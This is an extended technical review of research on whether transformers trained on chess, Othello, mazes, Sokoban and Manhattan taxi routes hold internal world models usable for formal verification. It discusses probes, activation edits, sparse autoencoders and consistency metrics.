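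Balogh and Jelasity attribute these failures to an illegal move in 44.5% of the games and to a wrongly predicted ending in 50.2%. The two figures add up to slightly less than the total. A wrongly predicted ending also breaks the rules, but it is weaker evidence that the network has lost track of the pieces.

Wrong endings also explain why the Lichess network, oddly, failed more often when White followed the network's suggestions than when White moved at random. When White followed the suggestions, the network ended 21.2% of games too early and made an illegal move in only 3.0%. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns, so the network was partly reproducing how people end games.

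The Lichess network looks much more robust than the other network in games with familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it tends to play strong moves, which keep the game close to its training data. It probably also wins quickly, which leaves fewer moves in which to err, as its games against the random opponent lasted only about 50 single moves after the opening. When games began with random legal moves instead, the strongest opponent's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 such moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. These openings are both stranger and longer than the original ten moves, and a control with human openings of the same length would have separated the two effects.

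The findings also hold with a different way of choosing moves and with a different architecture. The strongest opponent still succeeded 95.8% of the time when the network that was trained on 10 million random games sampled from its four most likely items instead of always taking the most likely one. It succeeded 97.9% of the time against a network with the LLaMA architecture that was trained on the same games.

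Even so, the search covers only some of the histories included in the definition. After the opening, Black's moves are always the network's own, so the search misses histories in which Black played differently. The program also looks only one reply ahead. A network that made no errors in all 1,000 games could still fail after many other legal histories.

### Beyond the training length

Many of the networks fail abruptly once a game passes 150 single moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. The effect is strongest in networks trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves. The random opponent beat the Lichess network of this kind in 91.4% of games, after an average of 131.7 single moves beyond the opening. Illegal moves and wrong endings before the 150-move mark seem to account for only about 17% of the games, so most of the failures probably came after it.

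Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the networks do not use an abstract board independent of the game's length. A simpler possible cause is that these transformers add a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach. A network could use the board correctly up to move 150 and then fail because the untrained vectors disrupt its calculations. The LLaMA networks encode sequence position differently, and some of them make legal moves beyond the limit, although they too become less reliable around it.

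Either way, the network's output depends on the game's length as well as the board, just as the output of Karvonen's networks depended on the players' strength. A proof about such a network would have to include the game's length in the state or cover only games of up to 150 moves.

### Evidence that the decoded board is not used

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. They used probes to decode the board from the last layer, just after a completed move. For networks trained with the standard objective, the probes classified 95.5% of squares correctly on the largest random dataset and 97.0% on Lichess. With joint training, both figures rounded to 100%.

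If the network chose its moves from this board, an opponent that corrupted the board should cause many illegal moves. The probe-based opponent increased the probe's errors, but it beat both networks in the table less often than random play did.

When this opponent forced an illegal move, the decoded board usually showed correctly that the move was illegal, but the network played it anyway. The move was legal on the decoded board in only 14.4% of cases for the network trained on 10 million random games and 19.3% for the Lichess network. (One sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of these figures, but the table's caption defines them as here, and only that definition fits the paper's conclusion.) The share of moves that were legal on the decoded board was higher for networks trained on little data, at up to 57.5%.

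Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last-layer vector. One gives the direction that increases the probe's error fastest, and the other gives the direction that increases the next-item prediction error fastest. Their cosine similarity, averaged over 10,000 games, was at most 0.034, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. They infer that reading the board and predicting the move rely on independent parts of the vector.

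Joint training made the board almost perfectly readable but hardly affected the moves. With the standard objective and 10 million random games, the rate of legal moves went from 99.86% to 99.85%, and the strongest opponent's success rate went from 97.2% to 97.6%.

### How a network could use the board and fail these tests

Consider a network whose middle layers write the board b into one part of the residual stream. A later layer calculates the move from it, g(b), and writes the result into another part. At the end, the vector is

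$$x = (b,\, g(b)).$$

The probe reads only the first part of the final vector, and the output step reads only the second. The probe's gradient therefore has the form (v, 0) and the move's gradient has the form (0, u), so the two are exactly perpendicular. Editing b in the final vector does not change the move, because g has already run. Joint training adds nothing, because the board is already readable. Yet the board alone determines the move in this network.

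Several experiments on real networks are consistent with this. Edits to Karvonen's smaller chess network and to the Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues worked in the middle layers but had little or no effect at the last layer. *MetaOthello* reports a rotation that converts a network's activations for Othello into those for Iago, the version with scrambled move tokens. Applying the rotation at any of the first seven layers made the network predict Iago's moves almost perfectly, but applying it at the eighth and last layer did not.

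The small cosines are also weak evidence because nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 for d = 768, so the result would be unsurprising whether or not the network uses the board. If anything, an average of 0.034 over many games suggests a slight overlap, because random cosines would average out to zero.

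The probe-based opponent may also be weak because it maximises the probe's error over all 64 squares, and a mistake on a distant square rarely makes an illegal move look legal. Some errors may come from the probe rather than the network. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, although Karvonen and colleagues report that linear chess probes had previously succeeded only with the labels "mine" and "yours". Without joint training, the probe for the network trained on 10 million random games was wrong on about 12% of the squares where there was a piece or the probe predicted one.

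When a network makes an illegal move despite having a correct board, it may have misapplied the rules rather than ignored the board. For example, to tell whether a king may step onto a square, a player has to check whether any opposing piece attacks that square. Balogh and Jelasity sort the failures into seven types and regard only two, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, as clear signs of a wrong board. The most common types include choosing a piece that can't move, perhaps because it can't block a check, and breaking a more complicated rule, such as castling.

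The probe also does not read the vector that produces some of these errors. It reads the vector at the end of White's move, from which the network predicts only the starting square of its reply. The network predicts the destination one step later, from a new vector. If a bishop starts from a legal square but moves like a rook, the error occurred at that later step.

The joint training result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a network can break the rules even when the board is perfectly readable at its last layer. But the probe's training requires an accurate board only at that layer, which may be too late for the board to affect the move.

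### Edits in a similar network

The closest comparison is a chess network that Davis and colleagues trained on 94 million human games. It also has 12 layers and 768 dimensions and uses the same notation. Their probes were most accurate at the seventh and eighth layers rather than the last.

Using the probe's vectors to delete the piece that the network was about to move raised the probability on moves legal without that piece from 41.0% to 88.8%. The direction of the vectors was essential, since adding random vectors of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors. But, as in Karvonen's test, merely discouraging moves of that piece could produce much of the increase in probability.

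One example from the same work avoids this problem. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues edited the internal board so that Black's pawns stood on e5 and d7 instead of d5 and e7. White's e4 pawn was now blocked and had nothing to capture. The probability of moving it became negligible, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn rose to 76%. The edit did not change e4 or d2, so the network must have computed some of the consequences of the new board.

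This is only one position, but together with Karvonen's 92% success rate for deleted pieces, it makes it likely that the board plays a causal role in the middle layers, at least in networks trained on human games. Balogh and Jelasity's networks might still differ, especially those trained on random games or to predict all legal moves. Their evidence shows that the board decoded from the last layer has little influence on the final step, but doesn't rule out an influence earlier.

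### An experiment that would decide

Researchers can settle this on the same networks, which Balogh and Jelasity have released with the board probes in *chess-models*. They would need to train new probes for every layer, with separate ones for each side's turn and for the vectors that predict starting squares and destinations. Then they could edit one layer at a time, and several together in case later layers restore the old board.

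The edits should not change the squares where the network's preferred move starts and ends. For instance, if the network is about to move a rook along an open file, the researchers could add a pawn in its path. A network that uses the board should stop making that move but still make moves that the pawn does not block. Random vectors of the same length and pawns added on irrelevant squares would serve as controls. If edits work in the middle layers but not in the last layer, the inference from last-layer probes fails. If edits based on accurate probes fail at every layer and in every combination, the case against a causal board becomes much stronger.

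The games that the strongest opponent has already won can be used for a second test. Just before an illegal move, the board represented in the network's middle layers may contain an error that makes the move look legal. If editing that board to correct the error also prevents the illegal move, the network made the move because it had the position wrong. If the board was already correct, the problem is in how the network chooses a move from it. In that case, a checker could not predict the network's moves even with a perfect decoder and the rules of chess.

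## Mazes: editing the connections a path-finding model uses

Othello and chess networks have to infer the board from the moves, whereas a maze-solving network is given its map as a list of passages between cells and only has to find a route. This list is already a transition relation in the model checker's sense, because the cells are the states and each passage is a possible step between two of them. If a network stores the list internally and uses it to choose a route, an analyst could read both the states and the transitions from the network.

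### A maze written as text

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. Each training example first lists the maze's passages in random order, using four tokens for each: a cell, a connector, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. It then gives the start, the target and the shortest path between them, which is the only route because the mazes have no loops.

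The text never mentions walls. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, which uses the same format, describes a wall as a missing connection. A six-by-six maze has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells. If every cell is reachable and there are no loops, 35 of these pairs have a passage. The other 25 pairs have walls between them, which the network has to infer from missing entries.

### A map that researchers could read but not edit

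Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) studied this task earlier in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. They trained a linear probe for each side of each cell to predict whether there was a wall. All the probes used the same vector, taken at the marker just before the path begins. In the best network, the probes averaged above 90% accuracy at layer 2.

Some of that accuracy requires no information about the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there. On a six-by-six grid, they account for 24 of the 144 answers. An accuracy of 90% would still leave about 14 wrong answers per maze, far too many for a checker that has to search the map for routes.

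The network's own paths were also unreliable. On six-by-six mazes without loops, they reached the target 99.2% of the time but kept to the passages only 84.0% of the time, so in at least 15% of the mazes the network reached the target by going through a wall.

During training, the map became readable at about the time the network's performance improved most sharply. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses the map. Spies and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, report that attempts to edit the map with linear probes had failed, so they looked for the passages in another way.

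### How attention gathers a passage

They studied their two best networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which have six layers and about 19 million parameters each. The networks differ mainly in how they encode a token's position. Stan adds a learned vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into the attention calculation.

| | Stan | Terry |
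|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-layer heads that gather passages | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Features that encode a passage | One specific, one shared by all passages | One specific |

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer copy information about each passage's two cells to the semicolon that follows the passage. The cells are one and three positions before the semicolon.

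Stan's heads divide this work by the colour each cell would have if the grid were a chessboard, where neighbouring cells always have opposite colours. One head attends mainly to cells of one colour and another to cells of the other, so together they pick up both ends of a passage in whichever order the text gives them. A third head usually splits its attention between the two. After about the 25th passage, the heads instead attend to the positions five and seven back, which hold the cells of the previous passage. A complete five-by-five maze has only 24 passages, so this switch affects only larger mazes.

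### Finding a feature for each passage

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. It first computes a list of non-negative numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features,

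$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

which drives most features to zero for any given input. The hope is that each remaining feature stands for something recognisable.

Spies and colleagues trained one autoencoder per network on the residual stream after the first layer. Each autoencoder expands the stream's 512 numbers into 2,048 features, of which about 28 are active at a time in Stan and 21 in Terry. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction left both networks' average token error unchanged. For Stan, this is good evidence that the features preserve the information the network uses, because replacing the stream with zeros raised the error from 6.35 to 8.61. For Terry, zeros raised the error only from 8.18 to 8.52, so the test would hardly reveal a poor reconstruction.

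The researchers next worked out which feature belonged to which passage. Comparing mazes with and without a passage gave unclear answers, because opening a passage can also change the route and therefore the features that represent the route. They instead trained a decision tree for each passage on 10,000 examples, half of them with the passage present. Each tree used the features at a semicolon to predict whether its passage was present, and the researchers matched the passage to the features the tree relied on.

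In Terry, a single feature identified a passage almost perfectly. Stan's trees needed both the passage's own feature and feature 1422, which they used for every passage. A second autoencoder trained on Stan showed the same pattern.

The features also fit the account of the attention heads. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without that passage, the passage's feature changed. In Stan, the affected features were for the parts of the grid expected from the heads' attention patterns. Terry's heads also affected features, but without a clear pattern.

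### Why the probe edits may have failed

Spies and colleagues blame Stan's two-part code for the earlier failure in networks with learned positions. Let g be the direction of the shared feature and v the direction of one passage's own feature. A probe trained to detect the passage can settle on a mixture,

$$w = \alpha g + \beta v.$$

Such a probe may classify well, but its direction w can still be a bad one for editing, because adding w to the stream changes the shared feature along with the passage.

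The probe-based edits may also have failed because of where they were made. The 2023 probes read the map at the marker before the path, whereas the autoencoder features are at the semicolons. If the network finds its route using the information at the semicolons and makes little use of the copy at the marker, editing that copy would fail even with a perfectly clean direction. Applying probe-based edits at the semicolons would distinguish the two explanations. In chess, edits based on linear probes succeeded more than twice as often as those based on autoencoders, so autoencoders are not better for editing in general.

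### Switching passages on and off

To open a passage, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample. They did this at every semicolon, because a passage that isn't in the text has no semicolon of its own. To close a passage, they set its feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 mazes and counted it a success if the network then acted as the changed maze required. In one example, switching on Terry's feature 250 opened a passage between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and the network changed its route.

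Opening passages worked more often than closing them. In Stan, 35% of the additions succeeded and none of the removals did.

Stan's zero on removals is weak evidence about its features, though. Each removal test starts from a maze with an extra passage, which the edit should remove, and Stan can't solve mazes with more passages than it saw in training, so it was already failing before the edit. The evidence for a real difference between adding and removing connections therefore comes from Terry. Even for Terry, only the removal tests start from a kind of maze that was missing from the training data, because an extra passage in a fully connected maze creates a loop.

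Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent, which would fit a text that lists only passages. Information about a passage may also survive an attempt to remove it. Switching off a feature at the semicolons doesn't change the vectors at the two cell tokens, and later layers might recover the passage from those. Adding a passage doesn't have this problem, because no token marks a wall. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024) lists incomplete removal among the known weaknesses of such edits, along with unintended changes to other properties.

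Stan's 35% is surprising because Stan fails when the additional passage is written into the text, as it has no trained vectors for the extra positions. An edit adds the passage without lengthening the text, and Stan can then sometimes use it. Its route-finding evidently works with more passages than its input format can hold.

A checker therefore cannot use the set of active passages alone as Stan's state, because the same passages can lead to a correct path or to a failure depending on whether an edit or the text activated them. The state also has to include the length of the text, as with the chess networks that broke down after 150 moves.

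### What a checker needs to know about walls

Suppose an analyst wants to prove that a maze-solving network never steps from cell A into cell B, where there is a hazard. She decodes the passages, finds none between A and B, and concludes that the step can't happen. Write Step(h) for the step that the network takes after input h, and P(h) for the set of passages decoded from its activations. Her proof requires

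$$\mathrm{Step}(h) \in P(h)$$

for every input in the scope of the claim. In other words, when a passage's feature is off, the network must not go through.

Removal edits test this requirement, and they worked less well than additions. Additions test whether the network will use a passage when its feature is on, which would help to prove that the network can reach its target. The analyst may get a false alarm about the hazard if the network ignores a passage that the decoder reports, but she gets a false guarantee if it walks through a reported wall.

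Walls are also harder to decode because they have no feature of their own. A passage's feature turns on at one semicolon, so to infer a wall, the analyst has to check that the feature is off at every semicolon. Any passage the decoder misses becomes a wall on the decoded map. If the decoder missed 0.1% of passages, up to 3.5% of mazes with 35 passages would contain a false wall.

The input in this task already contains the correct map, so a map decoded from the network is useful only if it predicts the network's steps, including the wrong ones, better than the input does. Steps that cross a wall are the obvious cases to examine. If the decoded map has a passage there, it explains the error. If it doesn't, the network did not follow the map, and a proof based on that map would have missed the step.

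### Editing a plan in Sokoban

The strongest recent edits in a navigation task changed a plan rather than a map. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Unlike the sequence models discussed so far, the agent sees the whole eight-by-eight board at every step. It is also recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state has 32 numbers per square in each of the agent's three layers.

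Linear probes read two facts about each square from these numbers: the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". Together, the values trace the future routes of the agent and the boxes.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short solution and a longer one. The agent normally took the short one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector where the long route began. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection, and used random vectors of similar length as a control.

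| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This test is demanding because the edit has to redirect the whole solution, not just the next move. But the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would have kept to the new plan after a single edit. An analyst would need to know that to treat the plan as a state with its own transitions.

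Language models give less consistent results. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a map from gpt-oss-20B as it moved around a grid. Replacing activations one layer at a time with those from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that similar replacements did shift a model's answers, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers.

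*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) tested whether later layers still need the original record of moves. The researchers erased a grid-navigation model's vectors for all past directions at the input to a chosen layer. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, the model almost always failed when they erased the vectors in the early layers, but it was right every time when they did so at layer 8. By then it had gathered what it needed from the directions into other vectors. An edit at that depth would no longer have to compete with the recorded directions, and such competition may be what undermines removals in the maze networks.

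The Sokoban agent also has an explicit signal for "no way through", which the maze networks seem to lack. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent and found that particular channels of its internal state hold the planned moves in each direction, so reading them requires no probe. Over 10,000 steps, editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits.

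Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the agent extends a plan. Certain weights carry activity from one square to the next in the direction of the move, so they encode how each action changes a position. At walls and other obstacles, negative values stop the plan from going further and can travel back along it, erasing the steps that led to the dead end. The researchers describe the weights as part of a learned transition model. Here the rule for moving between squares comes from the network, not a rulebook, but a checker would also need the rest of the transition model and a proof that the negative values block every impossible step.

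## Manhattan taxi routes: correct turns from an inconsistent map

A maze network receives its map in the input, but a network trained on taxi routes must infer the map from the routes. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues introduced compression and distinction scores to test whether such networks infer it correctly. Their networks almost always predict a legal turn, but often treat two routes to the same intersection differently.

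The routes run on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives the origin, the destination, the turns ("N", "SW" and so on) and an end marker. The researchers trained one network on 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For a second network, they lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic, did this 50 times, and collected 31 million "noisy" shortest paths. They trained a third on 91 million random walks, in which every turn is a random choice among the available streets.

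All three networks passed the usual tests of whether a network has learned the street map. Their top-ranked turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. A linear probe of the last layer identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the network trained on shortest paths, 92% for noisy shortest paths and 99% for random walks, compared with 10% for an untrained network. The networks' routes between new pairs of origins and destinations were valid 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of those from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

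### Differences that appear only after several moves

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. In cumulative Connect-4, where a move is legal as long as its column has room, a predictor with no information about the board almost always picks a legal move.

Similarly, many Manhattan intersections share the same legal turns. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal turns and found only 104 different sets. A network could therefore predict legal turns perfectly for a while with only a rough representation of the kind of intersection it had reached.

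Two different states always differ in some continuation, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Vafa and colleagues look for the shortest places where the difference shows. Let L_W(q) be the set of series that are valid from state q in the world. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between states q₁ and q₂ is

$$B_W(q_1,q_2)=\{x\in L_W(q_1)\setminus L_W(q_2):\ \text{all shorter beginnings of } x \text{ are valid from both}\}.$$

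A tiny version of the game has two columns, L and R, with room for two disks in each. One game has opened with L and another with R. Either column is legal next in both games, so the legal next moves don't distinguish them. The series RR, RLR and LRR, which make up the boundary, each add two disks to the right column. They are legal after L, but after R their last move illegally puts a third disk in that column.

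Now consider a predictor that rejects a column only if the last two disks both went there.

| Series | Legal after L | Legal after R | Predictor after L | Predictor after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Yes | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| RLR | Yes | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| LRR | Yes | No | Accepts | Accepts |

It finds one of the three differences, so its boundary recall is 1/3. The only difference it reports is a real one, so its boundary precision is 1. In general, write L_m(s) for the series that the model accepts after history s, and B_m for the boundary computed from these sets. For histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to q₁ and q₂,

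$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap(L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B_W|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap(L_W(q_1)\setminus L_W(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

The distinction scores are the averages of these two numbers over pairs of different states. The compression score uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories, and 0 otherwise. The histories LR and RL both leave one disk in each column, but the small predictor rejects RR after LR and accepts it after RL, so this pair scores 0 even though one of the two answers is right.

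### The scores for the three networks

In the taxi task, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the destination determines where the route may end. There are about 21 million such states. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues chose a state at random, generated two histories of equal length that lead to it, and sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one of them. The network passed if, after the other history, it also gave every turn in all 30 continuations a probability above 1%.

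They also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination in time.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
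| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. When the detour was instead the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network completed 51% of routes at the highest detour rate. This is a milder test than the one in chess, where opponents search for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

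The compression score is strict because a single failed check fails the whole pair, and a pair with 50-turn continuations involves 1,500 checks. If the checks were independent, a network that failed about one in 2,200 would score 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 1.00. A score of 0.50 therefore means that small inconsistencies are common over a whole route, not that the network is wrong about half the city.

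Distinction is easier, at least for random pairs of states. No more than about a tenth of Manhattan's intersections share the same set of legal turns, so at least nine in ten random pairs differ in which turns are legal next. The low recall of the shortest-path networks can also be explained, at least in part, without assuming a faulty map. A network with a perfect map that predicted only shortest paths would give most legal detours almost no probability, and the score would count those detours as missed. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, which compare the network's own predictions with one another.

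The network's scores also depend a good deal on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as accepted. With a 1% threshold, a legal turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other counts as an inconsistency. For the random-walk network, raising the threshold to 10% lowered compression to 0.16. Lowering it to one in a million raised compression to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because nearly every turn then exceeded the threshold. A threshold of one in 10,000 gave the best balance, with 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall. No threshold made the network match the city's automaton.

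### Drawing the map from the routes

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each network and reconstructed the map that the routes imply. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and follows real streets for as long as it can. When a route turns in a direction where there is no street, the algorithm adds one to the nearby intersection from which the rest of the route can be followed for longest, subject to limits on the length and number of streets.

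The map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional slips by a network with the right map could explain these errors, the researchers took valid routes and changed a random turn in as many of them as the network had got wrong. The map reconstructed from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that such slips don't explain the errors.

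This control rules out randomly scattered errors, but not a network that has the right map and sometimes has the wrong position on it. At those times, the network would follow the streets of another part of Manhattan, and the algorithm, which always assumes the right position, would draw those streets in the wrong place.

### An accurate map with an unreliable position

Beckmann and colleagues found evidence for that explanation inside the same random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging its activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. In the 18th of 48 layers, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes.

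The researchers also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. They used pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination, but by different moves. They subtracted the direction representing the taxi's actual intersection and added the direction representing the other intersection. In 200 such cases, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. It never chose that move without an edit.

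The network also represents where streets lead. The researchers trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict which intersection a move would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections held out of their training. Their combined predictions are closer to a transition table than anything in the Othello or chess experiments, but a checker could not use a table in which about one successor in nine is wrong.

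The network computes the current position partly from the positions it represented at earlier moves. Erasing those positions from the vectors at earlier moves cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing all but the last six cut it only to 91.7%. Routes can have up to 99 turns and the network has 48 layers, so the updates can't form a strict chain in which each finished position produces the next.

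The network goes wrong because origins and destinations are typically farther apart in the test routes (32 moves) than in training (9 moves). Late in a long route, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap, with 90% of their variation in only 244 dimensions, so another intersection's signal can override the correct one or interfere with it. States at least 60 moves into a route and 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of the test but more than half of the failures.

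The compression results fit this account. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the position decoded correctly after both histories. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. The errors evidently arise during the long continuations, not where the histories meet.

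Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move improved all the results, but none became perfect. The share of test routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

I think this reply rebuts the claim that the random-walk network has an incoherent map. But it doesn't change the behaviour that Vafa and colleagues measured, and that behaviour is what matters for verification. In 24% of the illegal moves that Beckmann and colleagues classified, the correct intersection was still the strongest signal, but weaker signals from other intersections made an illegal turn likely. In these cases, a perfect decoder would report the correct intersection, and a checker with the correct street map would rule out the turn that the network then takes. The decoded intersection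 and the destination fully specify the state of the taxi ride, but not the state of the network, because they omit the weaker signals that affect its next turn.

### Why random games and random routes help

Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games, and found the same contrast between training sets.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 10% random detours |
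|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The compression test favours the first network somewhat, because its histories come from random games. It also mostly covers openings, since the boards must occur in at least two of 1,000 simulated games and random games diverge quickly. But the championship network also failed the detour test, which starts from its own play. Detours at 1% of moves reduced its share of legal games from 100% to 66%.

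Random data have two advantages over shortest paths. They include every legal move from a state, even bad ones, so training penalizes a network that rules any of them out. They also reach the same state through many different histories. Shortest paths do neither, because they contain no wrong turns and no recoveries from them.

The amount of data also differs, but that can't be the whole explanation. The random-walk and noisy-shortest-path networks have the same architecture, with 1.5 billion parameters. The noisy-path network had a smaller dataset but went through it five times, so it processed 8.4 billion items in training, against 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. It still scored 0.05 for compression. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 17% of intersections from it, although it did represent the direction of the destination.

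Random training data do not solve every problem. In chess, the network trained on 10 million random games lost to the strongest opponent far more often than the network trained on human games did. Even a random walk rarely visits some situations, such as being far from the destination late in a long route.

### What Othello networks carry over to a new task

The tests so far examine a network doing the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a network generalises when it learns something new. They reasoned that if a network organises games by board, then after a little further training it should treat two move sequences alike when they produce the same board.

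Their inductive-bias probe gives every board a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers train the network further on 100 labelled examples, record its answers on other move sequences, and repeat the process with 100 sets of labels. Write φ(x) for the board after sequence x and m̂(x) for the retrained network's answer. Two scores compare the answers across the repetitions:

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')],$$

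$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')].$$

R-IB is high if sequences with the same board get the same answer, and D-IB is high if different boards often get different answers. The researchers rescale both so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 means a perfect score.

A transformer whose top-ranked Othello move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same architecture without training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network generalise by board.

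To find out what the model used instead, the researchers split the pairs of different boards by whether the same moves were legal on both. D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest, and it was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in every one of the five architectures they tried. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but frequently still had exactly the right legal moves.

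*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* traces this preference to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next move, which rewards the model for tracking a square only if it affects the current legal moves. A simpler factor may also contribute, since boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common and the comparison does not control for that.

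These results are compatible with the earlier finding that linear probes read 99.6% of squares correctly. Vafa and colleagues also found that training on Othello greatly helped the transformer learn real facts about the board, raising its accuracy on which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. The inductive-bias probe measures which distinctions a network uses to generalise after a hundred examples, and the network may contain many others.

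The same paper applies the method to a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. After the transformer was trained further to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes this failure to the transformer's lack of a few general biases, such as a preference for spatial smoothness and for recent observations. Transformers with these biases added did learn the Newtonian model.

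### Why legal next moves are too coarse a state

Suppose an analyst grouped boards that have the same legal moves and treated each group as an abstract state. In the two-column game, the histories L and R fall into one group because both columns are still open. Playing R after L leaves both columns open, but playing R after R fills the right column, so the same move from the same group can lead to two different groups.

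Keeping both successors leads to false alarms, and keeping only one can lead to a false guarantee, as with the label "far" in the corridor. Othello boards with the same legal moves cause the same problem, because the same move can flip different discs on each board.

The analyst could produce complete states by splitting every group whose members lead to different groups and repeating this until nothing changes. This can take a long time. In Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, for example, an empty board and a board with one disk differ only after as many as 1,000 further moves. Each split also requires the network's activations to distinguish the boards being separated.

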